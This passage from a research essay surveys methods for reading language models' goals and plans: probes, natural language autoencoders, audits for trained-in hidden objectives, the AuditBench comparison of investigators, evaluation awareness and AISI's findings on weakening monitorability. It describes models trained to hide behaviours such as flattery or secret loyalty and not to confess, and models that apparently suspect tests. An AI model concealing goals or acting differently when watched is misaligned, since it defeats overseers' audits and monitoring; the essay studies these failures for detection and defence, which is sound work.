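A system may also search even if its network doesn't search within a forward pass. As a reply to *Searching for Searching for Search* points out, a language model can write down ten options, rate them and choose the best. A network that never compares plans in its activations could compare them in its reasoning trace or run a search program to do it. Vendrov's reassurance would apply only if researchers had checked for these forms of search too. Even then, it would apply mainly to unprecedented plans, and much less to the goals that a network's habits already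 serve.

### Reading goals and plans directly

Researchers who mainly want to know a model's goal can try to read it without first finding a search. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its earlier predictions to guess later ones. The decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations after the model's written reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before it. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning worked better, and the decoder got the first five moves all correct from them in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1% of cases, but that rate is easy to beat because routes across a grid often repeat the same move.

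The accuracy of the probe's map of the grid also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. A researcher who probed the model only right before it acted would find the next move more easily but might miss much of the long-term plan.

These experiments did not establish that the model uses the information the probes decode. Patching activations changed the model's choice only when the researchers replaced every layer at once, and only at the grid itself or immediately before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect.

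Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take a more open-ended approach. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

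error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for, so the method is closer to the broad measurements that Kees and janus wanted.

When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" and "habit", another possible rhyme. They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. The model switched to the new rhymes about half the time. Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the original rabbit experiment, so greater competence hadn't made the plan unreadable in this example. The two studies used different methods, so they don't show whether the plan had become easier or harder to detect.

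Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find a secret motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motivation led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motivation in under 3% of attempts when it had only other tools and in 12% to 15% when it could read the autoencoders' descriptions. That is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

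The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the false claim that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic therefore looks for repeated themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) identify a deeper problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation, even if it misstates what the activation does. For example, a description might say the model believes it is being tested when the activation only tracks whether the prompt looks artificial. Making the prompts more realistic would reduce the activation in either case, so this test can't show which interpretation is right. The steering experiments don't settle the question either, because changing an activation to match an edited description might affect the model much as adding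 an instruction would.

Researchers can find a planted objective more reliably if they know which prompts bring it out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) trained hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, into two open models. It compared answers that expressed an objective with answers that didn't, and found features that were 5 to 22 times as active in the first group. Strongly suppressing these features eliminated the planted behaviour and had no visible effect on the other answers. The method doesn't assume that the model performs search, but an auditor who didn't know which prompts brought out the objective couldn't make this comparison.

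### Watching a model during training

A final model may be harder to interpret than earlier versions saved during training. Commenters on Wentworth's post worried that a deceptive system would hide its goal from interpretability tools, and one suggested running the tools throughout training to catch the goal before the system learned to hide it. This could also help if search is amortized, because researchers might see the model comparing options before memory replaced that process.

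Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that early versions of a model can be informative. Some early versions of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a non-native speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The researchers could correct this problem, which was unrelated to search.

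This method is still impractical for continuous monitoring because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Probes take less compute and can follow a whole training run, but only for things researchers have already thought to measure. This limited what Nagar and Tan could learn from their tic-tac-toe models.

### Harder and unfamiliar problems

Kees and janus recommend studying networks on "searchy" tasks such as mazes and chess. Harder problems could also lead a system that usually relies on memory to search, as they seem to do in people and in the Sokoban network. The problems need to get harder as systems improve. GPT-6 Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could, so a problem that forced an older model to search visibly might not force a new one to.

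On hard problems, though, it is difficult to tell whether a system has a different goal or is just failing. In the grid experiment, the share of correct moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Arghal and colleagues used their probe's map to estimate how the model represented the grid. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because a faulty map will make some wrong moves look right. Still, many of the failures probably came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a different goal.

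A problem also has to be unfamiliar in a way that affects the system. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping its start and goal did not significantly change the model's performance. The experiment didn't measure whether harder grids produced more search. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the model's plans, its reasoning and the effects of intervention at each level of difficulty.

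### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests check for a harmful tendency and don't require knowing how the system produces it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared these tests with tools that examine activations. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

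| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools worked from the model's text alone. They had a second model write a wide range of prompts and gave the investigator all the results. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But the logit lens helped little on any of these models, as did sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features.

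Behavioural tools worked best on models that had learned a behaviour by reading documents about it. Their advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. An unintended goal that developed because training rewarded certain actions might be more like these harder cases.

The comparison also depends on who uses the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help, because the investigator didn't use it enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or failed to draw a conclusion from it. A more capable investigator might therefore get more from the activations than Haiku 4.5 did.

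Any behavioural test is less reliable when the system recognises it as a test. Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16% of coding runs where it could take destructive actions, although it never said so. On a popular coding benchmark the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in a sample of real conversations. If Šekrst and Geld are right, these figures might partly measure how artificial the prompts were.

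In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other Claude models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening faster than they expected. The monitors are often language models that read another model's actions, its written reasoning or both. They don't have to find a search procedure in the activations, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning has less to read when a model can solve hard problems without writing out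 its reasoning.
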